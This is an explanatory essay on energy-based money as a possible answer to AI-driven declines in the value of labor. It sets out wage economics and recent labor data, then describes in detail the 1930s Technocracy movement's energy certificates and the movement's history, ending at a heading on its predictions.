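# Energy-Based Money and the Distribution of Income When Human Labor Loses Its Value

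## What wages do now, and what an energy unit was meant to replace

Energy-based money is a loose term for proposals to price goods, or distribute claims on them, in units of energy such as the kilowatt-hour. The best-known proposal came in the 1930s from the Technocracy movement, a North American group that wanted engineers to run industry. It proposed to abolish money and wages and give every adult an equal share of energy certificates that would expire if unspent. Other writers have wanted a currency closer to ordinary money, backed by energy as the dollar was once backed by gold. In 2026 Elon Musk and others revived the idea for an economy run by artificial intelligence (AI). The underlying question is how to distribute goods, if not through wages, if machines do most of the work and people can no longer live by selling their labor.

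### The two jobs of a wage

A wage is both a price for work and an income. Employers offer it to draw people's hours away from other uses, and differences in pay steer people toward the jobs that employers most want to fill. As income, a nurse's salary determines how much of the country's bread, housing and electricity the nurse's household can buy, so nobody has to decide that household's share separately.

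Wages are both the price of labor and a household's means of buying goods. When employers no longer need the hours, the price of labor falls, and households that depend on wages can buy less bread even though there is no less of it. Pensions and disability benefits already give an income to people who do not work, but taxes on other people's wages pay for a large part of them, so they might not survive a general fall in pay.

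Wages also spread income more evenly than property does. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explain that everyone has exactly one brain, while a person can accumulate capital without limit and leave it to heirs. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything, they quote US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for holdings of publicly traded stock. An economy that paid people only for what they own would therefore be far more unequal than one that pays them mostly for work.

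Economists divide national income into the *labor share*, the part paid to workers, and the *capital share*, the part paid to owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. If people work L hours at an average hourly wage w, and national income is Y, the labor share is wL/Y. The labor share can fall while wages rise if other incomes rise faster.

In economics, *rent* is income earned from owning something scarce, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. A plot of land beside a railway station would be there whether the tenant paid $100 a month or $10,000, so nearly the whole payment is rent. Most of what a customer pays to hire a delivery van is not rent, because nobody will replace the van when it wears out unless its owner recovers the cost of building and maintaining it, plus a normal return. A patent can also earn rent, because the law stops others from copying an idea that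 would cost almost nothing to copy.

### When a machine does the same work

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) explains the role of labor with three formulas for output. Before industrialization, output was Y = A·F(T, L), where A stands for technology, T for land and L for labor. Land was scarce and the population grew until an extra worker produced barely enough to live on. In the industrial economy, output became Y = A·F(K, L), where K is capital. People could keep building capital but could not build workers, so labor became the bottleneck, and pay rose about twenty-fold along with output. If AI and robots can do everything a person can, the formula becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M is the number of machines. Because M is added to L, one more machine would do exactly what one more worker does, and no employer would have a reason to pay more for the worker than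 for the machine.

An invented town with 100 workers and a fixed stock of buildings and land illustrates the effect. Its daily output, in dollars at constant prices, is 4,000 times the square root of the total number of workers and machines, so each additional worker or machine raises output, but by less than the one before. With 100 workers and no machines, output is $40,000. The last worker adds about $200, and competition among employers sets the wage at that amount. If a firm then offers a machine that does one worker's job, employers will hire machines as long as the next one adds more than it costs.

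| Daily cost of a machine | Machines in use | Daily output | Daily wage | Total wages | Machine hire | Income of building and land owners | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | 0 | $40,000 | $200 | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 | 50% |
| $100 | 300 | $80,000 | $100 | $10,000 | $30,000 | $40,000 | 12.5% |
| $50 | 1,500 | $160,000 | $50 | $5,000 | $75,000 | $80,000 | 3.1% |

Nobody wants the machine at $250, but at $100, a worker who holds out for $150 loses the job to it, so the machine's cost becomes a ceiling on the wage. Output still doubles, because the town now has 400 workers and machines in total, up from 100 workers. Even if wear and electricity account for the machines' entire cost, the town has $50,000 a day left over, compared with $40,000 before.

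The town can also afford to compensate its workers. Between the first row and the second, they lose $10,000 a day, while the owners of the buildings and land gain $20,000 in rent without having added anything to either. Half of that gain would restore every worker's old income and still leave the owners richer than before. Korinek makes the same point about the economy at large, where "a small sliver" of the extra output would be enough, but warns that getting political agreement to share it may be much harder than showing that there is enough to share.

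All this rests on the assumption that machines and workers are perfect substitutes. Korinek and Donghyun Suh ran simulations that vary that assumption. In their simulations, if there are always some tasks that only people do, and automation is slow enough, wages keep rising roughly in step with the returns to capital. If automation comes in a burst and then reaches tasks that only people do, wages collapse and later recover. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages grow at first but collapse before the 20 years are up.

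Some economists object that comparative advantage will always leave people something worth trading. Korinek agrees that trade will continue but denies that comparative advantage protects its terms. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, yet the combustion engine ruined their economic value. Korinek also expects demand for human therapists, athletes and clergy, and for judges where the law requires a person, though many of these exceptions may be temporary.

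How much a lower wage would buy depends on which prices fall with it. Korinek guesses that computers, robots and human labor may become cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. Machines can make more machines but not more land, and energy and raw materials are also limited, at least until people find better ways to obtain them. A claim on energy might then keep its value while an hour of work lost value, which is partly why energy appeals to people who want a new basis for income.

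### Where things stand in late 2026

AI has not yet displaced most human work. In November 2026, 59.3% of Americans aged 16 and over had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which republishes official figures. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, while forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, according to AP's *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labor force, which shrank by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3% over twelve months while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year before. One economist whom Rainey quotes sees the report as a sign of full employment, with too few idle people left to hire.

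The labor share has reached a record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, and 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point is about $330 billion a year. A different measure, which covers nonfarm businesses and includes the labor of the self-employed, was at its lowest level, 52.8%, in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). That measure stayed roughly between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

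Most of the decline in workers' share of income from its postwar range happened before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, for reasons other than AI. The chart accompanying *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows the business measure mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010.

The clearest signs of an AI effect are among young people looking for a first job. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell 16% in relative terms after they controlled for shocks to whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The adjustment came mainly through the number of jobs and much less through pay, whereas in the invented town everyone keeps a job at a lower wage.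 Employers seldom cut the pay of existing staff, but they can stop hiring, so the wage ceiling may first appear as fewer job openings.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022 because people there take longer to find work, not because more of them lose it. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, estimates that new graduates in the most exposed fields initially lost 5 percentage points of employment and 13% of earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, a gap of 4% to 5%. The estimate comes with the caveat that higher interest rates and the end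 of a pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the gap.

That warning should be taken seriously. Brookings' review *Research on AI and the labor market* cites work by Iscenko and Millet which found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT and about when interest rates rose. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. They used the government's household survey, whose sample is much smaller than ADP's, so they could have missed an effect confined to a few occupations, though probably not a collapse. An October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*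 (2026). Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" so far, with signs that AI was replacing workers, especially younger ones, in some sectors.

Forecasts of AI progress have changed much faster than the employment figures. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its dates sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows the work. Before then, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. They changed their minds largely because METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed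 that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up.

The forecast concerns research inside AI companies. For wages to collapse across the economy, firms would also have to build robots and chips in enormous numbers, and employers would have to reorganize around them. Even if the forecast is right about 2027, the fall in wages could come years later.

### Counting in energy, backing money with it, and sharing it out

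One response is to keep the two roles of the wage together. In an essay that Irwin and Brown describe, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues for using revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than rely on cash payments. The Technocrats instead wanted to cut the tie between work and consumption altogether. Their plan is easy to confuse with other uses of energy in economics, but the functions of money help to distinguish them.

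Money serves as a *unit of account*, in which people state prices and debts; a *means of payment*, which they hand over; and a *store of value*, which they keep to buy something later. A dollar does all three, but other things perform only some of these functions. A lunch voucher pays for a meal but is worthless after its expiry date, and a house stores value but isn't used to buy groceries.

Suppose a bakery uses two kilowatt-hours to make a loaf, including the energy that went into the flour. Recording that figure in the books instead of a dollar amount is *energy accounting*. It changes only the unit of account. The entry doesn't give anyone a right to the loaf, and a government could keep all its industrial records this way while still paying everyone in dollars.

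An *energy-backed currency* is tradable money whose issue, redemption or value is tied to a quantity of energy. For example, a power company might redeem each note for ten kilowatt-hours. A loaf that takes two kilowatt-hours to make need not cost a fifth of a note, because buyers and bakers still settle the price, and rent on the bakery's site or a shortage of bakers can push it well above the value of the energy used. People can save these notes, lend them and grow rich in them, but someone without a wage or property has none. Energy backing may or may not make money more stable, but it doesn't by itself change who receives an income.

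Giving every adult an equal claim to energy settles who receives an income. If a community of 1,000 adults can spare 500,000 kilowatt-hours a month for making consumer goods, each adult gets a monthly claim to goods that took 500 kilowatt-hours to make. The claims are equal because of the rule for issuing them, not because they are measured in energy. A government that applied the same rule in dollars would be paying a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

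Technocracy's energy certificates would have given people equal claims on goods and services, measured in energy. They were not a backed currency, because people could not trade them, and they expired, which made them a poor store of value by design. Wages both determine who can consume and motivate people to work. The certificates would have replaced only the first function, so getting people to do the work that machines still left required a separate arrangement.

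## The Technocrats' case for energy certificates

The Technocrats thought machines were cutting the working hours that industry needed so fast that wages could no longer buy what industry could make, so they designed the energy certificate to replace wages as the way to distribute goods. Two texts from the 1930s describe the scheme in most detail. The *Technocracy Study Course* (1934) is a 22-lesson textbook from Technocracy Inc., the movement's main organization. No author is credited, but M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist later famous for predicting the peak of US oil production, probably wrote much of it. Later followers put the lessons online as the *2010 On Line Technocracy Study Course project* (2010). The other text is an article that Harold Fezer wrote for the magazine *Technocracy* in July 1937, better known as Technocracy Inc.'s pamphlet *The Energy Certificate* (1938).

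### Fewer hours for every ton

Lesson 14 of the course, *More About Growth Curves*, uses coal as its main example. Around 1830, a miner with a pick and shovel needed about 12 hours to dig a ton. By the early 1930s, the American average was 1.33 hours, and strip mines, which used giant shovels to dig coal near the surface, needed about half an hour. The hours needed per ton would keep falling even without new inventions, because most mines had not yet installed the existing machines.

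In the Technocrats' general argument, total employment in hours is Q × h, where Q is the number of units industry makes and h is the hours of work each unit takes. Mechanization keeps lowering h, but employment still grows while Q rises faster than h falls. The Technocrats agreed that this had happened for most of the industrial era, but they believed that output was now leveling off, as a colony of yeast does, while h kept falling. Industrial employment had peaked in about January 1920. Employment in car making had peaked in 1923, six years before car production did. Output per hour in manufacturing had doubled between 1920 and June 1933, with half of the increase coming after 1930, so the Depression had not slowed mechanization.

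Two well-known scientists, Karl Compton and Robert Millikan, had argued on the radio that science creates jobs, since car makers employed more people than wagon makers ever had. The Technocrats replied that the car industry had grown while total output was still rising quickly, and that a new industry could not raise employment in the same way once output had leveled off. This reply depends entirely on output leveling off, and their evidence for that was weak. They drew the curve for hours from what they called "fragmentary data". American output went on growing for another ninety years, and most American adults still have jobs. The multiplication is still correct, and it would matter again if machines began to save hours faster than new demand added them.

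Lesson 14 also concedes that fewer hours need not mean unemployment, because employers could shorten the working day until there was a job for everyone. But a shorter day reduces the income of people paid by the hour. Lesson 21, *The Design*, argues that hourly pay distributed goods tolerably well as long as producing more goods required more hours. Once output could rise while hours fell, wages would fall behind output, goods would go unsold, and factories would close and stop paying wages too. Large firms made the danger worse, because thousands of small workshops would hardly ever all shut at once, but a dozen big plants under the same financial pressure might. Nearly 100 million Americans in towns depended on such plants for food, heat and water.

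The argument needs more support for its claim that falling wages leave goods unsold, because the income that workers lose may go to the owners of land and machines, who can spend or invest it. The Technocrats responded by blaming money itself, since it also lets owners hold on to their income.

### Why they would not simply hand out money

The Technocrats called any economy that exchanges goods by value a *price system*, whether individuals or the state owned the factories. Lesson 15 contrasts it with the way an army clothes its soldiers. The quartermaster's department buys uniforms from a manufacturer, which is trade. It then issues them to soldiers, who sign for them. This is not trade, because the army still owns the uniforms. The Technocrats wanted to supply a whole continent's civilians the same way.

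The Technocrats argued that goods have value only because they are scarce. Diamonds would lose most of their value if someone learned to make them for a cent a carat, and air has no value, although nobody can live without it. They defined money as a general form of debt, a claim on anyone in the community for goods of a given value. They considered a measure that changes with scarcity useless to an engineer who wanted to know what a good physically took to make.

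Lesson 21 uses an example to argue against money. Suppose a country plans to produce $200 billion of goods in a year and gives the public $200 billion to buy them. Prices may change during the year, so the money may not buy everything. Some people will save, so some goods will go unsold and factories will cut production. Others will take their neighbors' shares through trickery or gambling, and some households will go without. The winners can use their gains for bribery and eventually buy control of industry. Because a dollar stays in circulation after it is spent, people can use it in the same ways in later years.

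Only the first fault, shifting prices, has to do with counting in dollars. A government could deal with the others by issuing dollar vouchers that carried the holder's name, expired on a fixed date and became void once spent.

The Technocrats nevertheless rejected reformers whose complaints were close to their own. Social Credit, the movement of the British engineer C. H. Douglas, also held that people's incomes could not buy everything that industry made, and proposed paying everyone a national dividend in money. Fezer dismissed "social dividends," along with inflation and deflation, on the grounds that they presuppose scarcity. He was kinder to Frederick Soddy, the British Nobel laureate in chemistry who wanted to stop private banks from creating money. Fezer wrote that Soddy had come "remarkably close" to the answer before remembering that he was an English gentleman. Lesson 15 lists Soddy's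 *Wealth, Virtual Wealth and Debt* as further reading.

The joke reflected an objection that Douglas and Soddy both still set a value on goods. Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy in Plain Terms* (1939) lists Douglas's Social Credit with socialism, fascism and communism among the "Symptom Doctors", who treat the effects of the price system but leave it in place. This is a good reason to reject Douglas's dividend only if pricing itself causes the problem. If people are short of income, a dividend in dollars would help them too.

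### Working out the share and the price

Edward Bellamy had imagined much of the scheme fifty years earlier in his best-selling novel *Looking Backward* (1888). In his Boston of the year 2000, every citizen receives the same amount of credit at the start of each year. Shop clerks punch the cost of purchases out of a pasteboard "credit card". Citizens cannot transfer credit to each other, and any they have not spent by the end of the year normally goes back to the nation. Bellamy kept the dollar as a unit for stating prices, although no dollars change hands.

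The Technocrats used energy instead. They reasoned that nothing moves without using up energy, so every good and service has an energy cost that engineers can measure. Lesson 21 explains that a gallon of gasoline drives a Ford about 15 miles. Worn valves raise the energy cost of the trip, but a change in what people would pay for the trip makes no difference. Being able to measure energy cost does not show that it is a sound price.

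Planners would budget for two years at a time. They would first decide how much energy the continent could afford to use, and then deduct what it needed to run, maintain, replace and expand its industrial plant. Next they would deduct the cost of services that people use in common. Fezer lists local transport, public health and a minimum of housing space for each person, and Lesson 21 adds schools, hospitals and the care of children. Everyone under 25 would receive a maintenance allowance. Adults over 25 would share what was left equally, women receiving the same as men and independently of them. As a formula, each adult's share is

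a = (E − P − S − Y) / N

where E is all the energy in the budget, P is the energy for industrial plant, S is the energy for common services, Y is the energy for the allowances of the young, and N is the number of adults over 25.

An invented continent with 80 million adults over 25 and 60 million younger people shows the sums.

| Two-year budget | Trillion kilowatt-hours |
|---|---|
| All energy converted (E) | 10.0 |
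| Running, maintaining, replacing and expanding plant (P) | 4.0 |
| Common services (S) | 1.5 |
| Allowances for people under 25 (Y) | 0.9 |
| Left for adults over 25 | 3.6 |

Dividing 3.6 trillion by 80 million gives each adult 45,000 kilowatt-hours for the two years, or about 62 a day. Each younger person gets 15,000. Lesson 21 uses a more generous illustration of 100,000 kilogram calories per person per day, which is about 116 kilowatt-hours. A kilogram calorie is the calorie on food labels, so this is about forty times the energy in a day's meals.

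The price of a good is the energy used in a production run divided by the number of items produced. If a factory and its suppliers use 1.2 million kilowatt-hours to make 60,000 pairs of shoes, each pair costs 20 kilowatt-hours, and an adult who buys a pair has 44,980 left. If the factory finds a way to halve the energy used, the price falls to 10. If the shoes come into fashion, the price stays at 20 and the factory makes more of them.

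The shares add up to exactly the energy budgeted for consumer goods, so the public can always afford everything industry makes for it within that budget. This was the Technocrats' solution to unsold goods. It works only if the accountants charge each unit of energy once. If they have already deducted the energy for building a shoe factory, they must leave it out of the price of shoes, or the shares will be too small to buy the output.

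### A purchase on the 205th day

Fezer's pamphlet shows a used certificate whose codes describe one transaction. The buyer is a man born in the St. Louis district who works in the Cleveland district, as number 11 of 22 blowing-engine operators in the blast-furnace department of a steelworks. At 9:05 in the evening, on the 205th day of the year, he buys men's low shoes, size 11, width E. A machine subtracts 23 units for the shoes from his balance of 13,090 and punches the new balance, 13,067, into the next blank in his booklet.

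Like a check, the slip has no face value until he uses it, and he signs it when he buys. The used slip goes to a central accounts office, which cancels it and records the purchase, so the store does not receive 23 units to spend. He can get more blanks if he runs out, because his income is the balance in the office's books, not the slips themselves. A later generation of Technocrats, in the *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010), accordingly defined the certificate as a sales slip. They also allowed that the energy cost on it would be an approximate figure for a whole batch of goods.

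### What each rule was for

Only the person to whom a certificate is issued can use it. A thief cannot spend it, and its holder cannot gamble it away or offer it as a bribe. The holder cannot lend it either, so no class of creditors can form. The Technocrats wanted every person to be sure of a share, and they thought that any claim people could trade would end up with those who were best at getting it from others. The rule also prevents gifts, so a father with units to spare could not give them to a daughter who had used up hers. The 2010 supplement accepts this and adds that adults would not be able to hire one another.

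The certificates expire to protect the production plan. The continent's industrial cycle, including slow crops such as Cuban sugar cane, takes somewhat more than a year, so Lesson 21 rounds the budget period up to two years and voids all unspent claims at the end. If the plan allows for burning four billion tons of coal but people buy goods that need only three billion, industry slows and the other billion tons stay in the ground. If people could keep their unused claims, they would enter the next period able to demand five billion tons' worth of goods from a plan made for four. The Technocrats saw no hardship in the rule, because every adult's income would continue until death and nobody would need savings for old age.

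People could spend certificates only on things they consumed themselves. Fezer would let them own clothes and personal belongings, but no factories, land or machines. Without this rule, equal shares would not stay equal, because an owner could charge others to use what he owned. Even cars would belong to the community, and passengers would pay for transport by time and distance. The engineering reason for this, given in Lesson 22, is that the average car was in use for about one hour in 24. If each car ran for ten times as long, a tenth of the cars could carry the same passengers.

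Producers would learn what people want from records of purchases instead of from prices. Photoelectric cells would read the holes in the used slips, and clerks would sort the results every day by product, district, occupation, age and sex. Lesson 21 compares the result to the instrument panel of a power plant. If size 11 shoes were selling quickly in Cleveland, the shoe industry would find out within days and make more. *Technocracy in Plain Terms* describes every purchase as a vote on what to produce, and argues that such votes are fair only if everyone has the same amount to spend.

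Energy accounts would also affect how engineers designed goods. Lesson 22 compares three tires. One takes 100 arbitrary units of energy to make and lasts 20,000 miles, one takes 120 and lasts 30,000, and one takes 600 and lasts 100,000. That works out to 5, 4 and 6 units per thousand miles, so the factory should make the middle one. By the same rule, razor blades should last for years, though a company that makes its money selling blades has no reason to want that. If a blade lasted three years instead of three days, the country could scrap about 99% of its razor-blade factories.

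Collecting all this information would let officials know what everybody bought, and where and when. Fezer lists tracing a person's movements across the continent among the system's uses and shows no unease about it. The 2010 supplement goes further and proposes a "consumer profile" that would qualify a hunter for a gun or a licensed pilot for flying supplies. It argues that income now limits who can buy such things, and that something else would have to if everyone had the same large income. Replacing prices with permits would give officials great power over what people did with their leisure.

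### Work without pay

Adults would still have to work, but their income would not depend on it. Hubbert argued for this in an August 1936 article, which Resilience's *Hubbert's Prescription for Survival, A Steady State Economy* (2004) quotes at length. He calculated that keeping one North American at the average standard of living took the energy of nearly ten tons of coal a year, more than anyone could give back through their own work. He concluded that nobody earned what they consumed, that everyone was living on "a free gift from heaven", and that the simplest way to share the gift was equally. Fezer put human effort at less than 2% of all the energy in use and left it out of the accounts.

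This shows that muscle power no longer matters much, but not that work no longer matters. The blowing-engine operator adds almost no energy to the blast furnace, yet the furnace may go cold if he stays at home. His employer pays him for skill and attention, which an energy account does not measure.

One of the Technocrats' better arguments was that unequal incomes would be pointless if even an equal share came to more than most people could use, and that equal shares would make the bookkeeping much simpler. Another was that if a machine halved the hours in a job, workers with a fixed income could work half as long without facing the dismissal or halved income that threatens workers on hourly pay. Hubbert concluded that society could cut working hours as far as technology allowed without making anyone poorer.

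Lesson 22 sets the obligation at 660 hours a year, in 165 shifts of four hours, for people aged 25 to 45. They would work four days and then have three off. Forty-one of these seven-day rounds would leave 78 days a year for vacation. Over twenty years, the work comes to 13,200 hours, or about six and a half years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. Shifts would be longer at first, six or perhaps eight hours, while the continent rebuilt its industry. Seven groups of workers would take their days off at different times, so that factories could run day and night and beaches would not be crowded every Sunday. Husbands and wives in different groups could ask for a transfer.

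Part of the saving in hours would come from abolishing jobs that existed only because of money. *Technocracy in Plain Terms* lists salesmen, insurance agents, bankers and advertising men. The new order would move them to other work or, if they were over 45, retire them. People who could not work would receive the same income as everyone else, "simply because the recipient happens to be a human being" living in North America.

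Superiors would appoint people to jobs according to ability, as the telephone company did. Lesson 21 leaves people who can work but refuse out of its plan without explaining what would become of them, and Fezer ruled out the obvious penalty by forbidding any cut in anyone's purchasing power. Bellamy had given the problem more thought. In his novel, unpopular trades have shorter hours until enough volunteers come forward, and a man who persistently refuses to work goes into solitary confinement on bread and water. The Technocrats apparently expected few people to refuse, because working lives would be so short. Few might refuse a pleasant job, but the plan offers sewer cleaners neither more income nor shorter hours than park keepers.

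### A scheme for abundance only

Fezer wrote that the certificate would not suit a society living under scarcity, or a region that depended heavily on others for energy and resources. This restriction follows from pricing goods by the energy used to provide them. Suppose that 5,000 families want to spend August in one of 1,000 lakeside cabins. A cabin by the lake takes no more energy to build and heat than one ten miles inland, so both cost the same number of units, and the families cannot be sorted by what they would pay for the lake. Bellamy had also seen this problem. In his Boston, the nation raises the price of anything scarce until only the people who want it most will buy it, and since everyone has the same income, no one can outbid others by being richer. The Technocrats could not do this without giving up the principle that energy cost changes only when the process does.

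The Technocrats' case relied on abundance. *Technocracy in Plain Terms* promised each person goods and services worth $20,000 a year at 1929 prices, ten to twenty times what the average person then had, but left out the proof. Lesson 21 adds that consumption has a natural limit, since a day has only 24 hours and people sleep for a third of them. Equal shares could then be larger than most people would conveniently spend. If so, the certificate would seldom limit what people bought, and would mainly count what they took so that industry could replace it.

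The limit is plausible for shoes and bread, but people who have enough of both may still want a better view or a house closer to their friends. More energy would let the continent build more cabins but would not create more lakeshore, and neither Fezer nor Lesson 21 gives a rule for deciding who gets to stay on the lake.

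## What happened to the Technocracy movement

The Technocracy movement designed the energy certificate, but no one ever issued one. The movement was front-page news for a few months in the winter of 1932–33 and lost most of its scientific backers in January 1933. Its membership peaked years after newspapers had declared the movement over. Howard Scott led it for nearly all that time, and much of what happened to it depended on how far people trusted him.

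### Scott and the first survey

In 1919 the economist Thorstein Veblen argued that financiers held back production to keep prices up and that engineers could run industry better. Scott, a newcomer to New York's Greenwich Village, joined the circle around Veblen and became chief engineer of a small research group, the Technical Alliance. The group planned to survey how much energy American industry used and how much waste it caused.

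In *The Technocrats 1919-1967*, Adair (1970) reconstructed what followed, using earlier dissertations and about a year spent among the last members in Vancouver. The Alliance's prospectus listed 17 people, including Veblen and Charles Steinmetz, an electrical engineer at General Electric. A colleague of Veblen's found that nobody had consulted most of the men on the list. Guido Marx, whom Veblen had brought from California to lecture to engineers, met Scott and "could not believe he was a trained technician". Marx also thought that Scott's survey would need the staff of a census bureau. The Alliance finished some smaller studies, including one of the lumber industry for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. In the spring of 1921, its executive committee asked Scott to hand over the account books. He refused, and the group dissolved with the energy survey unfinished.

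Scott seems to have had little formal education, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*, and his most notable engineering job was at a nitrate plant at Muscle Shoals, Alabama. His followers believed that he had trained in Europe, and a 1934 Vancouver bulletin credited him with "probably the greatest mass of engineering and scientific data" in any one brain. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0* (2026) adds that he hid his past and became furious when people asked about it.

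### The winter of 1932–33

Scott revived the survey at the start of the Depression with Hubbert and two former members of the Alliance, the architect Frederick Ackerman and the electrical engineer Bassett Jones. Walter Rautenstrauch, who headed industrial engineering at Columbia University, found them rooms there, and a relief committee supplied 20 to 30 unemployed draftsmen. They planned to draw 3,000 charts showing a century of output, jobs and energy use, and had finished about 150 by August 1932.

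That month the New York Times reported that the charts up to 1920 "clearly indicate the coming of the present depression", though the charts put the crash in 1930, not 1929. The crash had happened almost three years earlier. Fitting a curve to a known event is much easier than predicting it, but many readers credited the Technocrats with a forecast that economists had failed to make.

At least a quarter of American workers had no job that winter, so a theory about machines and unemployment found a large audience. Bankers invited Scott to one dinner after another, according to TIME's *Science* pages in December. The New York Times ran more than 100 articles touching on technocracy in three months, and a Los Angeles press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days. In London, The Spectator's *Technocracy* (1933) reported that "all America is talking" about technocracy.

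Opinion was turning against the Technocrats even before Scott made his worst mistake. The sociologist Henry Elsner, whose figures Adair reproduces, counted the New York Times articles that argued for or against them. From Christmas to January 14, 10 were for and 17 against. Over the next two weeks, 8 were for and 21 against.

Scott's mistake was a speech he gave on January 13, 1933, at the Hotel Pierre in New York. He spoke at a banquet of bankers, industrialists, economists and artists, and radio stations carried the speech across the country. He groped for words and left sentences unfinished. He told listeners who hoped for a program that Technocracy had "no theory of the assumption of power" and would leave the rest for later. He afterward said that he had left a sickbed to speak, and another time that someone had drugged him.

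Columbia's president disowned the group five days later. On January 24 the newspapers reported that Rautenstrauch, Ackerman, Jones and the economist Leon Henderson had resigned, saying they disagreed with some of Scott's statements. The American Engineering Council, which spoke for the profession, called technocracy the "cleverest pseudo-scientific hoax yet perpetrated", a remark that TIME's *Science* pages quoted in January. By January 28 Science News had published *Organized Engineers Repudiate Technocracy* (1933). The engineers' rejection did more damage than the cartoons, because the plan was for engineers to run the continent.

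### Gray suits and study classes

Scott's followers then split. The Continental Committee on Technocracy, whose main figure was the writer Harold Loeb, wanted reforms that an elected government could carry out. In 1934 it obtained federal money to survey how much the country could produce. It claimed 250,000 members, a number Adair considers clearly inflated, and over the next few years it dissolved into other reform groups. Scott's own organization, Technocracy Inc., refused all alliances. It expected the price system to collapse on its own and wanted trained people ready to keep industry running when that happened.

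New members took the study course one evening a week for 15 to 20 weeks. In 1938–39 the researcher A. W. Jones measured attitudes to corporate property in Akron, Ohio, on a scale from 0 to 32, where higher scores meant more support for the rights of corporate owners. Technocrats just beginning the course averaged 11.9, about the same as a random sample of residents, while those who had finished it averaged 2.9. The course probably changed minds, but Jones compared two separate groups of people, so some of the difference may be due to students dropping out because they disliked what they heard.

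On his 1937 tour Scott spoke in 64 places, 30 of them in Canada, and drew 6,000 people in Los Angeles and 2,500 in Calgary. He wore a gray suit and drove a gray car, and members began to copy both. They also had a salute and a badge, the monad, which looked like the Chinese yin-yang symbol. Technocracy Inc. kept its membership figures secret even from its members, but people who have studied the movement agree that it was largest between 1938 and 1940.

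### The ban in Canada

The Canadian government banned Technocracy Inc. on June 21, 1940, and lifted the ban on October 15, 1943. Adair gives both dates. In *The Last Utopians* (2018), Argyle confirms the second and says the ban began in June 1940. Prime Minister Mackenzie King told the House of Commons that one of the organization's aims was to overthrow the government by force. According to Argyle, nobody presented any evidence that Technocrats had advocated violence, and the government never explained why it lifted the ban.

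Scott had given the government two reasons to worry. When Britain declared war in September 1939, he telegraphed King that Technocracy Inc. opposed conscripting Canadians to fight overseas and would hold leaders who did so "responsible for their acts". By the following June he was proposing a plan he called Total Conscription, in which the state would take control of all labor, machines, materials and money until six months after the war. His delegates presented it to a meeting of municipal officials in Yorkton, Saskatchewan, less than three weeks before the ban. Scott believed that the plan had caused the ban, but some of the government's files were still closed more than sixty years later.

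Police padlocked the meeting halls and took the records. Joshua Haldeman, a chiropractor in Regina, was tried for belonging to an illegal organization, and Argyle reports that he was acquitted. Haldeman, Elon Musk's grandfather, later moved to South Africa. He died when Musk was two, so the family connection is poor evidence of where Musk got his ideas about energy.

In the United States the organization remained legal and became much more vocal. In early 1942 it bought advertisements in about 100 newspapers to promote Total Conscription, at first proposing Scott as director general of defense. *Publishers' Weekly* put the cost at $100,000. The movement was supposedly defunct, and nobody outside it discovered where the money came from.

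### From the motorcade to the remnant

On July 1, 1947, a convoy of 600 Technocracy cars from Los Angeles arrived in British Columbia, and 5,000 people paid a dollar each to hear Scott speak in Vancouver. The local section had prepared to sign up 500 recruits in half an hour. Three weeks later it was interviewing about 17 people a day.

The convoy also let members from distant sections talk to one another, and some discovered that they shared doubts. Twenty-five of them signed a proposal in 1948 for annual elections to the governing board, regular accounts and the names of the current directors, which Scott had never disclosed. He expelled them all, along with at least 75 others. A court ordered him to take them back, but the dissidents left and founded Technodemocracy, which soon broke up. Technocracy Inc. had perhaps 8,000 members at the time of the quarrel. When Adair studied the Vancouver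 section in the late 1960s, 15 to 20 people did most of the work. Scott died on January 1, 1970. A few dozen Technocrats were still active in Canada in 2007, and the organization still has a website.

### What the Technocrats predicted

Technocracy Inc. compared its predictions to astronomers' forecasts of eclipses, so it is fair to check the dates.

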